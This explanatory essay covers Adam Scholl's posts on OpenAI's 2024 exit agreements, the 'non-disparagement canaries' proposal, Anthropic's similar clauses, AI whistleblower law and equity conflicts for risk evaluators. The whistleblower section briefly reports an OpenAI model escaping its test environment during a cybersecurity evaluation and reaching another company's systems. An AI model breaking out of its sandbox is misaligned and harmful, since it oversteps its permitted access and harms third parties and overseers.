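# Adam Scholl on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and the accountability of AI companies

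## Who is Adam Scholl, and what did OpenAI ask departing staff to sign?

Adam Scholl writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, mostly on LessWrong, a public forum that began with essays on clear reasoning and is now one of the main places where people debate AI safety. He has written a handful of posts there and many comments on other people's. He often asks whether outsiders can rely on what AI companies tell them about their own safety. His best-known piece is *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which he wrote in May 2024 with the LessWrong user aysja. In it, they asked former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to say publicly whether a contract still barred them from criticizing the company.

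### Scholl's background and his view of AI risk

Scholl used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and has run others on AI risk for computer scientists. CFAR lists him among its staff alumni as "Instructor & Special Projects", with earlier work in politics, journalism and startups. In December 2019 he and other staff took questions from the public in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019). When a reader worried that CFAR was drifting away from science, Scholl answered that it was in the business of "helping create scientists, more than the business of doing science". He also conceded that CFAR had for a while employed a few people who seemed to him unhealthily enthusiastic about one group-conversation exercise.

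His most technical post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (August 2020), summarised an interview with Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Botvinick's group had used rewards to train a neural network with a memory on a series of similar tasks, and the network kept improving even after they froze the internal numbers that training adjusts. Botvinick took this to mean that a second learning algorithm had arisen inside the first, and Scholl thought this was relevant to the fear that training might produce systems that pursue goals of their own. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result was "extremely basic RL theory" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). He argued that choosing well between slot machines with unknown odds requires remembering past payouts, so a well-trained network will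 do so too, and the result should not change anyone's mind. The moderator who had promoted the post mostly withdrew the endorsement. Scholl replied that he did not "work in ML, or do safety research" and might have misunderstood, then asked why researchers with machine-learning publications had found the result surprising.

That admission matters less for his later work, which is mostly about contracts, incentives and trust. He was already turning to these subjects in *Safetywashing*, a post from July 2022. It opens with a small butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which by his account spends far more on advertising the preserve than on maintaining it. Environmentalists call this greenwashing. Scholl argued that as money and attention flowed into AI safety, more people would have reason to present their projects as safer than they were, and he proposed calling this "safetywashing".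 A commenter who had worked on AI ethics in 2018 remembered hearing the word often then, so Scholl seems to have reinvented it. His example was a startup that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the safest path to general intelligence. He added that he knew the company only from its website and might be missing something.

Scholl is pessimistic about the underlying danger. In a comment that probably dates from late 2024, he gave about a 15% chance that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, is easy enough for "prosaic" techniques to solve. These techniques are extensions of the methods laboratories already use. His estimate covers only whether they could work, not whether they would work when used by companies in a hurry. He has also written that he struggles to imagine success for the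 popular alternative of handing alignment research to AI systems, and that encouraging early demonstrations of it do little to change his mind.

Readers can reject Scholl's 15% estimate and still care about what former employees are free to say. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would presumably still want to hear from the people who watched it being done. But if Scholl's estimate is right, the stakes are much higher, because a company would be giving assurances about a problem it probably does not know how to solve.

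### The exit agreement, clause by clause

In mid-May 2024, two of OpenAI's most senior safety people, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and he and Leike led the company's "superalignment" team together. Leike's first public statement was "I resigned." Other former staff said almost nothing, and people speculated about what had gone wrong. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) gave a legal explanation for the quiet. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Five days later, Vox's *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* reproduced key documents from the hundreds of pages Vox had obtained.

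The agreement was a general release, a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's version included much more than this waiver.

**Non-disparagement.** The signer promised, for life, not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The law already punishes defamation and libel, so the promise mattered mainly because it also covered disparaging or derogatory statements, which can easily be true. It is doubtful how far a court would have enforced this. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who signed the agreement and went on to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she had assumed the clause could not cover true or reasonable criticism.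 She added that lawyers had since told her the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

**Non-disclosure.** The signer also promised to keep the agreement's terms and any settlement amount confidential "now and forever". The published sentence does not explicitly cover the agreement's existence, but Piper reported that merely acknowledging the agreement was a violation, and at least one former employee read it the same way. In practice, people who had signed could not explain their silence, so outsiders could not tell whether they were bound by an agreement or simply content.

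**Liability.** A signer who broke the promises of confidentiality or non-disparagement, or the further promises not to compete with OpenAI or solicit its people, committed a "material breach" and was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. OpenAI was worth some $80 billion at the time, so even a small drop in its value would have far exceeded any signer's savings. Scholl and aysja pointed out that one critical blog post could in principle ruin its author financially. But Barnes thought suing over reasonable safety criticism would be wholly against OpenAI's interests, and Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought enforcing the contract would have looked extremely bad.

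Under the non-interference clause, the signer agreed not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. Scholl and aysja took this to forbid any action that might damage the company's finances, which would cover a good deal of regulation. Hilton replied that they had badly overread the clause, which was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. One of them answered that "interference" in contracts usually means anything that disrupts or impairs business, and that such a broad list seemed meant to cover the company's valuation too. On 1 June, Scholl and aysja added a note to the post giving Hilton's view and saying that they were not lawyers and not confident he was wrong. The non-disparagement clause is troubling either way, but Hilton's reading of this one looks better to a layman, because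 the sentence names relationships with particular kinds of people and doesn't mention the company's value.

### The threat to vested equity

People signed to keep money they thought they already had. Startups like OpenAI pay much of their compensation in equity, which "vests" (becomes the employee's own) over several years. Staff tend to see vested equity as already earned, like last year's salary. In its separation letter, OpenAI told anyone with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Under contract law, each side must give something, called consideration, in return for the other's promise. The only consideration OpenAI offered for lifelong silence was equity the employee had already earned.

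In two cases that Vox examined, the termination papers expired after seven days rather than sixty. One employee asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI refused. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received an email warning that not signing could affect their equity and saying that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

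After one former employee refused the first agreement and found a lawyer, OpenAI removed the talk of cancelling his units from the new papers. It warned instead that he could not take part in future "tender events" unless he signed. OpenAI is a private company, so its equity has no open market. Holders can sell only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. A person excluded from every tender offer has equity that may be worth millions but cannot sell it. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

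The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI the power to do both things. A departing employee would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The documents also allowed OpenAI to reduce the holdings of any employee it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and to choose who could sell in a tender offer.

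Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known person to have refused. He said he left OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of ..." (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas). Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have turned out to be a huge sum in order to leave without signing. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's units and promised that it never would, even for people who had not signed. If so, Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end, but he refused to sign believing that he would, because of OpenAI's own paperwork.

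### What OpenAI said, and whom it released

OpenAI first responded after Piper's article was published. A spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

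The next day, 18 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on social media. He acknowledged that the exit documents had a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

The leaked papers make these accounts hard to accept as they stand. Kwon's signature is on a separation letter containing the 60-day threat, and Altman's appears three times on one page of the April 2023 incorporation documents. Chief executives no doubt often sign long legal documents without absorbing them. But OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and its representatives had been citing the equity rule to departing staff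 that same spring.

On 22 May, the day of Piper's second article, Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI also gave Vox a fuller statement, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". OpenAI messaged former employees on 23 May, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of them. Piper thought this a huge step beyond Altman's apology, but noticed that OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people from tender offers for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. A spokesperson would say only that former employees had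 historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

Former employees compared the emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the wording varied. Some had received the broad statement that "OpenAI does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which presumably covered the secrecy clause. A narrower version released its recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 noticed that they could now criticise the company but apparently still could not mention that they had once been barred from doing so. They wrote to the human resources department for permission to discuss it, and got it. Barnes worried that her release might not be legally binding, because it came as an informal email and the agreement she had signed could be changed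 only in writing signed by both parties.

The date of departure also mattered. Scholl and aysja say OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign such agreements since at least 2017, but in its early years it was purely a nonprofit and the 2017 employee had no equity to lose. The threat to equity applied to people who left from 2019 onwards. Piper commented under the post that, apart from the mutual cases, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a release email. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get one, though in every case that she knew of they could get a release by writing to human resources. She based this on about half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the releases, all of whom later told her they were free, and on many others who confirmed it afterwards. This is decent evidence about ordinary staff, but it is weaker for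 anyone still bound, who would have had to break the agreement to tell her, even though she had given out a number for confidential messages.

In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the person leaving. In its statement, OpenAI did not say who had one. Piper wrote that the group included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. Hilton guessed that it was the people who originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. If they were right, the general release did not cover some of the people who had seen the most of how OpenAI was run.

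## How was the canary proposal meant to work, and what did it reveal?

Scholl and aysja published the first version of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* on 30 May 2024, a week after OpenAI's release emails. They started from the secrecy clause, which kept signers from explaining their silence. By then, hundreds of former employees were working elsewhere in the technology industry, and anyone who assumed their silence meant they were content could have been badly wrong.

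### The list of people who may have signed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* includes a partial list of former OpenAI staff, compiled with some data from AI Watch, a site that tracks people in AI safety. Its figure of over 500 people who may have signed the agreement is a guess based on the money at stake, not a count of known signatures. In the 30 May version, 3 people had publicly reported being released. The later version, which includes a note dated 1 June, has 5. One of its footnotes still gives the total number of people free of the terms as 7, which is the sum of the original 3 and the 4 non-signers in the footnote, so the two authors probably forgot to update it.

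Scholl and aysja worried most about former staff who now had some say over AI safety. In the first version, they counted at least 12 in AI policy and 6 in safety evaluation, and named nine as examples. These included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart, and Beth Barnes of METR. They found it "hard to trust" that people could evaluate or regulate AI well while under a legal duty not to criticise a leading AI company or do anything else that might lower its value.

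The last part of that worry depends on their broad reading of the non-interference clause, which Hilton disputed. If he was right, a regulator who had signed could still write rules that cost OpenAI money. But the worry about evaluators depends only on the non-disparagement clause. One commenter suggested that a signer might reasonably fear being first author of a test report that was much harsher on OpenAI than on its competitors.

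Some of the nine examples were wrong. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed. Barnes had signed, but OpenAI had recently released her. Scholl and aysja removed all four names. Only one of the four people who answered had ever been under the agreement. That proportion may not hold for the full list, because people who never signed find it easiest to say so. But it is a good reason not to assume that everyone on the list had signed, including the five people whose names remained.

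### How other people's statements make silence informative

The proposal is named after the warrant canary. US intelligence agencies sometimes force a telecommunications company to hand over clients' data and forbid it to tell anyone. Some companies responded by stating on their websites that they had never received such a demand. If one arrived, the company could delete the statement without breaking the secrecy order, and readers who noticed would infer that it had received a demand.

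A non-disparagement canary is a public statement by a former employee that they are not bound by a non-disparagement clause. Scholl and aysja invited people to leave one in the comments or send it by email, and said they would update the list. Unlike a warrant canary, it doesn't require a statement made in advance. A reply in the thread gave an example in which OpenAI has released two former employees, Bob and Joe, but not a third, Alice. Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous once Bob and Joe say they have been released.

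How much more conspicuous depends on how many of the free people speak. Some invented numbers, which are not from the post, make this easier to see. Take 1,000 former employees, half of them bound, and assume that bound people never speak. If 2% of the free ones announce it, 490 free people stay silent alongside the 500 bound ones, and a silent person is bound with probability 500/990, or about 0.505. Their silence has told an outsider almost nothing. If 80% of the free ones announce it, only 100 stay silent, and the probability rises to 500/600, or about 0.83. In general, if *p* is the share of people who are bound and *s* is the share of free people who speak, then

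P(bound | silent) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)).

The first few canaries mostly show that the people who posted them aren't bound by non-disparagement agreements. Readers can infer little about anyone else until most people who are free to post a canary have done so.

That had not happened by the time the post was edited. Five people out of more than 500 is about 1%, and adding the eight whom the footnotes name as never having been under the agreement brings the total to less than 3%. For ordinary former staff, then, the proposal was close to useless, and an outsider could not reasonably conclude much from any one person's silence.

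A commenter who was not a lawyer had a different doubt, about the legal analogy. The usual case for warrant canaries is that the US government has much less power to compel speech, especially false speech, than to forbid it. It is not obvious that a similar limit applies to private contracts, which can require people to say things. The commenter still expected the proposal to work, because they found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for not volunteering a lie when silence could mean so many things. But a company could write its next agreement to prevent canaries. According to another commenter, Australia has already done something similar by making it illegal in some cases to disclose whether or not a government demand exists.

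This seems right, and it matters more for future agreements than for the 2024 one. A contract that required signers to claim they were free to criticize the company would make every canary useless, although a court might well refuse to enforce it.

### What former employees said in reply

Some people had a reason to stay silent even after OpenAI freed them to criticise it. The 2017 employee who had asked permission to mention the old agreement wondered whether others were holding back out of the same worry about the secrecy clause. The proposal can't distinguish such people from those who are still bound, because it relies on everyone who is free to criticise feeling able to say so.

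Irving's case raised the opposite question of whether someone who openly criticises OpenAI needs a canary at all. He had posted harsh remarks about the company during its boardroom crisis of November 2023, and a former colleague thought these showed well enough that he was willing to disparage it. Someone replied that he might be carefully testing the limits of what he could get away with, and so might still not be fully free to speak. Someone who is evidently Irving then settled the matter by commenting that he had left before any of his equity vested and had never been under such an agreement.

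Barnes gave the most useful answer, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement and could describe its effect on her. She couldn't recall the risk of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought signing had probably had some effect, but mostly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She also said that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies except with small numbers of trusted people, but she attributed this mainly to other causes.

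One was ordinary confidentiality, since criticism based on what a person saw inside the company would break their non-disclosure agreement anyway. A non-disparagement clause therefore adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information. Another was the companies' informal power. They can be less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against them, make life harder for the critic's colleagues, or lie about the critic to other employees. Many researchers also want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

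If Barnes is typical, a complete set of canaries would have left most of the problem unsolved. Someone could truthfully say they weren't bound by a non-disparagement clause and still be unable to repeat the most important thing they knew. Barnes preferred an idea of Christiano's that she called "underlined statements". A company would mark certain public claims, and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which would appear beside those claims. She thought this would suit promises to pause development at a given level of capability until some safeguard was ready. It would also let employees disclose what they know, which a canary doesn't.

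This is one person's account. She had since sold her OpenAI shares, and her organisation needs AI companies to cooperate with it. But her account fits the point that an unenforceable contract can still restrain people who take their promises seriously.

### Did the people who signed do anything wrong?

Hilton's other objection was that people in senior AI policy or safety evaluation roles already have a reason not to disparage companies in public, since they need to look impartial, so a non-disparagement agreement matters less. Another commenter replied that such people may still sometimes feel compelled to speak out, and that an undisclosed personal incentive not to is then a big deal. Hilton agreed that he had put his point too strongly. He called OpenAI's use of the agreements "highly inappropriate" and thought they did more damage the more credible the signer was. But he maintained that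 disparagement was not part of the job for most of the people named, and that how much the agreements mattered in practice depended on how constrained each person had felt. He thought some might not even have noticed the clause.

Hilton also thought the affair was mostly moot now that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract. One critic disagreed sharply, saying that people had gone into policy or leadership positions without disclosing that they had signed, and that these were "real breaches of trust". Another commenter thought it was unfair to say this about individuals without clear evidence that the agreement had changed what they said or did. The critic asked how anyone could get such evidence, when a person who obeys the agreement looks like a person who hasn't said anything bad about OpenAI.

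The answer was that it would be evidence if someone in a position of trust had to make a judgement about OpenAI and said something bland, and it later came out that they had probably known of something bad that ordinary confidentiality would have let them mention. That is a demanding standard, and nobody in the thread offered a case that met it.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Accusing a particular person of betraying the public requires evidence about that person, but wanting their conflicts of interest disclosed does not. A commenter illustrated the second point well by arguing that even if an imagined evaluator, Alice, could truthfully swear that the agreement had never influenced her work, outsiders would be unwise to believe her. The secrecy clause made this worse by forbidding her to tell them about the conflict of interest they needed to take into account.

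Piper had evidence that OpenAI had released nearly everyone, which bears on how much of the problem remained. She added that failing to release a large group after promising to would have been unpopular, hard to hide and of little use to OpenAI, and that it was "extremely unsurprising" that most people hadn't made public statements. She guessed that the policy people on the list were free too, if they had ever signed. In a reply on his user page, *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl thanked her and agreed about rank-and-file employees, but he was still surprised by the silence from people in policy and evaluation roles. An active non-disparagement obligation seemed to him "clearly disqualifying" for most such jobs, so he would have expected them to want to clear it up.

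The formula above shows what they disagreed about. Suppose Piper was roughly right and only 5% of former staff were still bound. If 2% of the free ones speak, a silent person still has about a 5% chance of being bound. Scholl in effect thought that *s* should be much higher among risk evaluators and policy officials. If it were 80%, a silent one would have about a 21% chance of being bound, which is high enough to justify asking, though that person would still probably be free.

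80% also seems too high. Hilton listed several mundane reasons for saying nothing: some legal ambiguity remained, people were taking their time, most of them didn't want to be associated with a controversy, and those with no wish to criticise OpenAI may not have thought their own position mattered much. Government officials presumably also stayed silent because they don't usually discuss their contracts on internet forums. Piper makes the stronger case about how many people were still bound, but Scholl is right that the public shouldn't have to guess whether people in these jobs are.

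Employers could fix this more easily than volunteers can. A commenter proposed that people taking independent leadership positions should clearly state their conflicts of interest, including legal obligations. If an institute asks every candidate and requires an answer, *s* is close to 100%, and a refusal to answer is strong evidence of a conflict.

### Anthropic's agreements

A few weeks later, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he knew from private information that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. He was confident that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to disparage the company or mention the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

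Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in July 2024 in a statement that appears in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

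Habryka called that last remark "a straightforward lie", with a question mark, because the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden any mention of the clause. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden this, though he thought McCandlish might not have known. Nanda also asked whether Anthropic would keep enforcing the agreements on subjects other than safety, and later reported that it had released him from his entire agreement. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He said everyone could now talk about having signed one, but the company would still honour its obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Habryka replied that this didn't answer his question, and asked for a plain yes.

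A startup founder in the thread defended the clauses as boilerplate. Both severance templates he had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss, and someone who refuses to sign typically loses a few weeks' or months' pay they hadn't yet earned.

That difference makes Anthropic's practice much less coercive than OpenAI's, but an outsider trying to interpret silence knew just as little in both cases. Anthropic's delay also looks bad. By its own account, it had started removing the terms on 1 June, but it told the public only after Habryka had spoken.

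There is no good evidence that the canary post changed either company's policy. OpenAI's general release came a week before the post, so the post can't have caused it. The 1 June change came two days after the post, but also two weeks after Piper's first article, and McCandlish didn't say what had prompted the change.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hilton, Kokotajlo and Nanda signed by name. Six others, four of them still at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The signatories argued that as long as governments had no effective oversight of AI companies, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from doing so. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it covers illegal conduct,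 and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

They asked companies to commit to four principles. First, companies would not make or enforce agreements that barred criticism on risk-related matters, or retaliate against such criticism by interfering with vested benefits. Second, they would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, they would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. Fourth, they would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The first principle covers the kind of clause that Scholl and aysja wrote about. The last goes much further and is closer to what Barnes had described as the main obstacle.

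The following month, a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and had required them to waive their right to whistleblower compensation, which would be illegal.

### Whistleblower law in 2026

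Legal protection for whistleblowers has improved only partly since then. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the remaining gaps. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Private-sector protections mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states other than New York protect only reports of legal violations. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

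California now has a law with protections for AI workers, SB 53. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only when the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer with good reason to fear a smaller disaster could easily go unprotected. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

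The main federal proposal is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to people who work on AI at private companies, so they would not have to identify a broken law first. It would also bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill, and reports that 22 groups wrote in support. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

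In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, this time also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the idea's best chance of a vote, though it was still only a proposal when they wrote in August. They also warned that retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

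Federal action could also leave AI workers in California with less protection than they have now. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. Workers could lose protection if Congress passed a provision like that without strong protections of its own, and if it covered SB 53's whistleblower rules.

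## Should the people who judge AI risk own shares in the company?

Whistleblower law protects people who have already decided to give a warning. In September 2024, Scholl turned to pay, which might stop people from deciding to give one. In his short post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, he wrote that even if alignment turns out to be easy, survival may still depend on getting the basics right, and that AI companies were mostly failing at this.

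### What an alarm costs the person who raises it

Scholl argues that owning equity gives safety evaluators a conflict of interest. AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity will probably lose value if the company stops building and releasing models, so an evaluator who raises the alarm risks losing a huge sum of money. The company could remove this conflict by paying evaluators in cash.

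The size of the conflict depends on three things: the value of the evaluator's equity (*E*), the fraction of that value a halt would destroy (*d*), and the chance that the alarm actually causes a halt (*q*). The expected loss from speaking up is

*q* × *d* × *E*.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator holds $3 million in equity, and the shares would fall 40% if the company heeded their warning. With a 25% chance of being heeded, the evaluator would expect to lose $300,000 by speaking up. If the company were certain to listen, the expected loss would be $1.2 million. So the more influence evaluators have, the more they stand to lose by using it. For someone paid in cash, *E* is zero, so the expected loss is also zero.

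Owning shares doesn't always give people a reason to play down risk. Shareholders have good reason to want an embarrassing fault found before customers find it, and a short delay to fix one may well raise the company's value. The conflict of interest is much worse when the company should halt for a long time, especially if competitors carry on. And because shares can't fall below zero, a shareholder's financial loss would be only a tiny part of the harm from a real catastrophe.

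Some commenters wanted to change the incentive instead of removing it. One recalled that banking law before the 1930s held bankers liable for twice the losses from a bank failure, and suggested personal liability for the people who control or finance AI development. Another proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. A third suggested paying evaluators nothing until they were proven right, and then awarding them a huge prize. Someone replied that this would exclude competent people who need an income, and that unpaid evaluators might take money from someone else. A more basic problem is that if a company heeds a correct warning, the disaster that would prove the warning correct may never happen.

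### Does owning shares make a warning more credible?

One commenter, who had raised a similar idea with various people, passed on the strongest objection they knew of. If evaluators hold as much equity as everyone else, they stand to lose a lot of money from a decision that might shut the company down, so colleagues can see that they mean it. Economists call this a costly signal. The objection also held that colleagues will feel some loyalty to evaluators who are ordinary employees on ordinary terms, and will be more likely to respect a painful decision from them.

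Scholl thought this was backwards. Ideally, an evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company then responds, preferably with actions it defined in advance. The result shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the message cost them personally. If it does, he wrote, that is evidence that "the risk management framework is broken". The commenter agreed but did not expect to live in a world where the framework works. They did not necessarily endorse the objection, and still thought companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

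Even if the framework is broken, the objection has a better reply than Scholl's. A financial loss that makes a warning more credible also makes warnings rarer. Someone who would lose $1 million by speaking will do so only when they are very sure or care very much, so colleagues can take the warning seriously. But they will hear fewer warnings about moderate dangers and learn less from the evaluator's silence. When nobody can measure a danger well, a company should want to hear doubts early, while they are still easy to check.

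The costly signal may still have some value inside a company. In a later thread, a commenter could imagine an employee persuading colleagues by pointing out that a halt would hurt everyone's equity, including the employee's own. The commenter thought it was better to have no conflict of interest when speaking to the public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest. Many people already believe AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

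### Who counts as an evaluator, and what would cash cost?

Another commenter doubted that companies had the cash to replace equity. Someone replied that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers around $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity, roughly $600,000 per person, would cost about $600 million a year for 1,000 employees.

But Scholl was proposing this only for risk evaluators, not for 1,000 employees. If a company had 50 evaluators (an invented number), the same arithmetic gives $30 million a year. A commenter mentioned that OpenAI was allegedly losing $5 billion a year at the time, and $30 million is 0.6% of that. The actual cost would be lower, because the company would keep the shares it would have given the evaluators and could sell them to investors. The person who had supplied the figures acknowledged losing track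 of the post's narrower scope.

They then raised a harder problem, which was that the company would have to define very clearly who is responsible for evaluations and release decisions, and people would find it more difficult to move in and out of those roles. A reply, apparently Scholl's, said that the most obvious candidates were company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who try to get a model to do something dangerous), and that even they seemed to receive equity. Job listings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI supported this.

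The proposal is much harder to carry out if it includes the company's leaders. A company can easily put 50 testers on cash salaries. But its founders own far more equity than any tester and usually make the final decision, and nobody in the thread explained how to convert their holdings into cash. If the rule covers only the testers, their report will be less biased, but the people who decide what to do about it will have the same conflict of interest as before. That is still worth $30 million, since leaders can't act on a danger that nobody reports to them, but it's only part of what Scholl wanted.

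### Conflicts of interest in policy work

Scholl had already raised the issue of leaders' equity that spring. On 29 April 2024, Karnofsky (2024) announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder he had helped build, for a think tank. He would work on how to spot dangerous AI capabilities early and what protections they require. He moved partly to make it clearer that he no longer influenced the funder's grants, especially because he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the major AI company Anthropic.

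Scholl replied that the conflict of interest seemed "more alarming if you're influencing national policy". He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether Karnofsky was doing anything about the conflict, such as converting equity into cash.

Karnofsky answered two weeks later that his wife had no current plan to divest fully and that the decision was hers. Her shares also carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was governed. He thought divestment would do little to reduce his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whether or not she held equity. His new role gave him no authority over grants, he said, and people would have to weigh his arguments with the conflict in mind. He added that he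 had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him.

The point about voting rights is good, and it applies to founders generally. If cautious founders sell their shares, the votes may go to people who care only about profit. Karnofsky's last reason, that selling would not make him neutral, is true but weaker. Scholl had asked about the money, and selling would reduce how much his family could lose from a pause. Karnofsky's openness at least lets readers allow for his interests, and OpenAI's secrecy clause had prevented such openness.

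In 2024, Scholl made a related complaint that a post by Richard Ngo on power-seeking in the AI safety community did not reckon with OpenAI, where Ngo worked. An author's employer may affect which examples he thinks of, though it can't settle whether his argument is right.

### Accepting the equity for now

Joe Carlsmith gave Scholl the fullest answer in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith had written for years about catastrophic AI risk and was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that describes that character. In the post, he estimated a double-digit percent chance that AI would destroy humanity's future. He also said he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company, or with its equity losing value.

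Scholl asked in the comments, "Why do you feel comfortable taking equity?" He thought one of the most basic precautions in such a job was making sure you wouldn't lose huge sums if you judged further training or deployment unsafe. He added that people with influence over risk assessment should ideally sell their other AI-related shares too, though he acknowledged that this was hard.

Carlsmith granted that the conflict of interest was real. He thought equity might bias someone's view of the risk, or that they might see the risk clearly and still prefer the outcome that paid them. In his view, both problems applied beyond safety staff, and most of all to leaders. Refusing equity would solve much of this, but not all, because someone on a cash salary may also be afraid to cause trouble.

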